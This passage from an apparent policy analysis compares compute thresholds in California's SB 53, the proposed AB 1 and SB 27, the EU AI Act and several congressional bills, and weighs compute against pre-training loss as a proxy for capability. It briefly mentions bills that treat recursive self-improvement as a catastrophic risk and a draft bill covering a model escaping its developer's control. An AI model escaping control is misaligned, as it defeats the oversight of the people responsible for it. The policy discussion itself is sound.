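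Legislators have already proposed changes without waiting for the department's advice. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10^25 operations. It would also place evaluators inside AI companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). On the same day Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for AI research. Mowshowitz writes that the two bills carry out the November report's recommendations and in places go further.

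SB 27 would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months, including compute and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). This test is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a sensible intermediate step, but its compute threshold is lower.

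A large laboratory would find it hard to avoid the spending test by training efficiently. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about 0.7% of that at 2024 prices. Anthropic could therefore keep all its models below 10^26 operations and still be one of the world's largest buyers of compute.

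### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said publicly that the change might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds (IT之家). Nobody can check this while the competitors keep their own training figures secret.

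David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He said the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27, a hundred times as many, and argued that the threshold would also cover developers of much less capable systems. Such rules impose fixed costs, which a rich company can absorb more easily than a small one, so they could protect Anthropic and its main rivals from competition (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

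McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. If several Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a leading model can use less than ten times as much compute as a model at 10^25. A developer just above 10^25 may still be well behind, but the difference in compute is a poor measure of how far behind it is.

The argument about cost is stronger. At the usual rate of hardware improvement, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $4 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. In the EU, a start-up that trained such a model would face the full duties for models with systemic risk unless it persuaded the Commission that its model posed no such risk.

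In California, the effect would depend on which parts of SB 53 legislators keep. If they keep its revenue test, a smaller company above the compute threshold would have only the lighter duties, which cost far less. Anthropic's proposal also targets large developers, and Mowshowitz finds that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier labs.

Independent developers who adapt other people's models also have some protection. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A programmer who fine-tunes Llama 3.1-405B on a small budget would not become a frontier developer even if the threshold were 10^25, although training the original model took almost four times that much compute. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a low threshold that imposes heavy duties on everyone, but much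 weaker if the threshold is combined with a revenue or spending test.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would not last indefinitely either. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about 18 months a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations using less than 10^25.

### What the pending bills would cover

The laws and proposals now differ in what they measure as well as in where they set the number:

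| Law or bill | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10^25, and others that the Commission designates |
| California SB 53 | In force | Models above 10^26; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Proposed | Models with over $5 million in compute costs, from developers whose models cost over $100 million in a year |
| California AB 1 | Proposed | SB 53's approach, with a threshold of 10^25 |
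| California SB 27 | Proposed | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research, with one model above 10^25 |

According to CSIS, the Michigan bill seems aimed at efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. New York's legislators had tried to cover such models by including distilled ones, but they removed the reference to distillation before the RAISE Act became law. CSIS thinks they probably saw that naming one technique was a flaw, because developers may find other ways to make a small model powerful.

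The main proposals in Congress differ most in what they would do to a covered system, which determines how accurate their definitions need to be. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports for frontier models and block state laws on model development for three years (Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). If Congress combined this block with a fixed compute threshold, states could not correct the threshold during those three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold in that time.

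Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined in November, would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. It also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Because the bill contains no binding federal safety standards, covering a few harmless models would do little damage. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under that bill, too broad a definition of an advanced model would delay harmless products, and too narrow a definition would allow a dangerous model to be released without review.

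The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced in November, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Training compute is poorly suited to this because, if Anthropic can advance the frontier without larger training runs, limiting how fast those runs grow would not hold capabilities to the same pace.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would let the government take the most drastic measure, blocking a model, only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). This test would rarely block a harmless model, but it could easily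 miss a dangerous one because evaluators would have to show that the harm was imminent, and nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

### The measure, the number and the pace of revision

Much of the problem with California's SB 53 comes from its choice of 10^26 operations as the threshold, because a lower number would have prevented it. The European threshold also measures training compute but is ten times lower, so it should cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. The 10^26 figure dates from 2023, when it was higher than the compute used to train any known model. A few models have since passed it, but other developers reached the frontier with less compute.

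Other mistakes would occur wherever the threshold was set. No compute threshold can cover DeepSeek-V2 but not Mistral Large, or GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5, because the first model in each pair used less training compute. Lowering the European threshold to 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-R1, but also many ordinary models that cost a few hundred thousand dollars to train. These mistakes occur because compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and they are becoming more common as developers gain more from data, post-training and reasoning.

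Some developers are considering pre-training loss as an alternative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November and suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with that company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on it would have missed the advance from GPT-4o to o1.

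Slow revision of the law has kept the wrong compute threshold in place for longer. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature acknowledged in that law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, among other concessions to the bill's opponents (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee).

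An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall ninefold over those two years, nearly the tenfold difference between 10^26 and 10^25. The Commission can act faster, both by amending its threshold and by designating individual models.

Being able to change a threshold quickly is of little use to a regulator who does not know it is wrong. In the spring of 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much training compute the Claude models had used, and some estimates were several times too high. SB 53 does not require developers to report the compute of models below its threshold. California's legislators learned how many leading models their law did not cover because one company chose to tell them.
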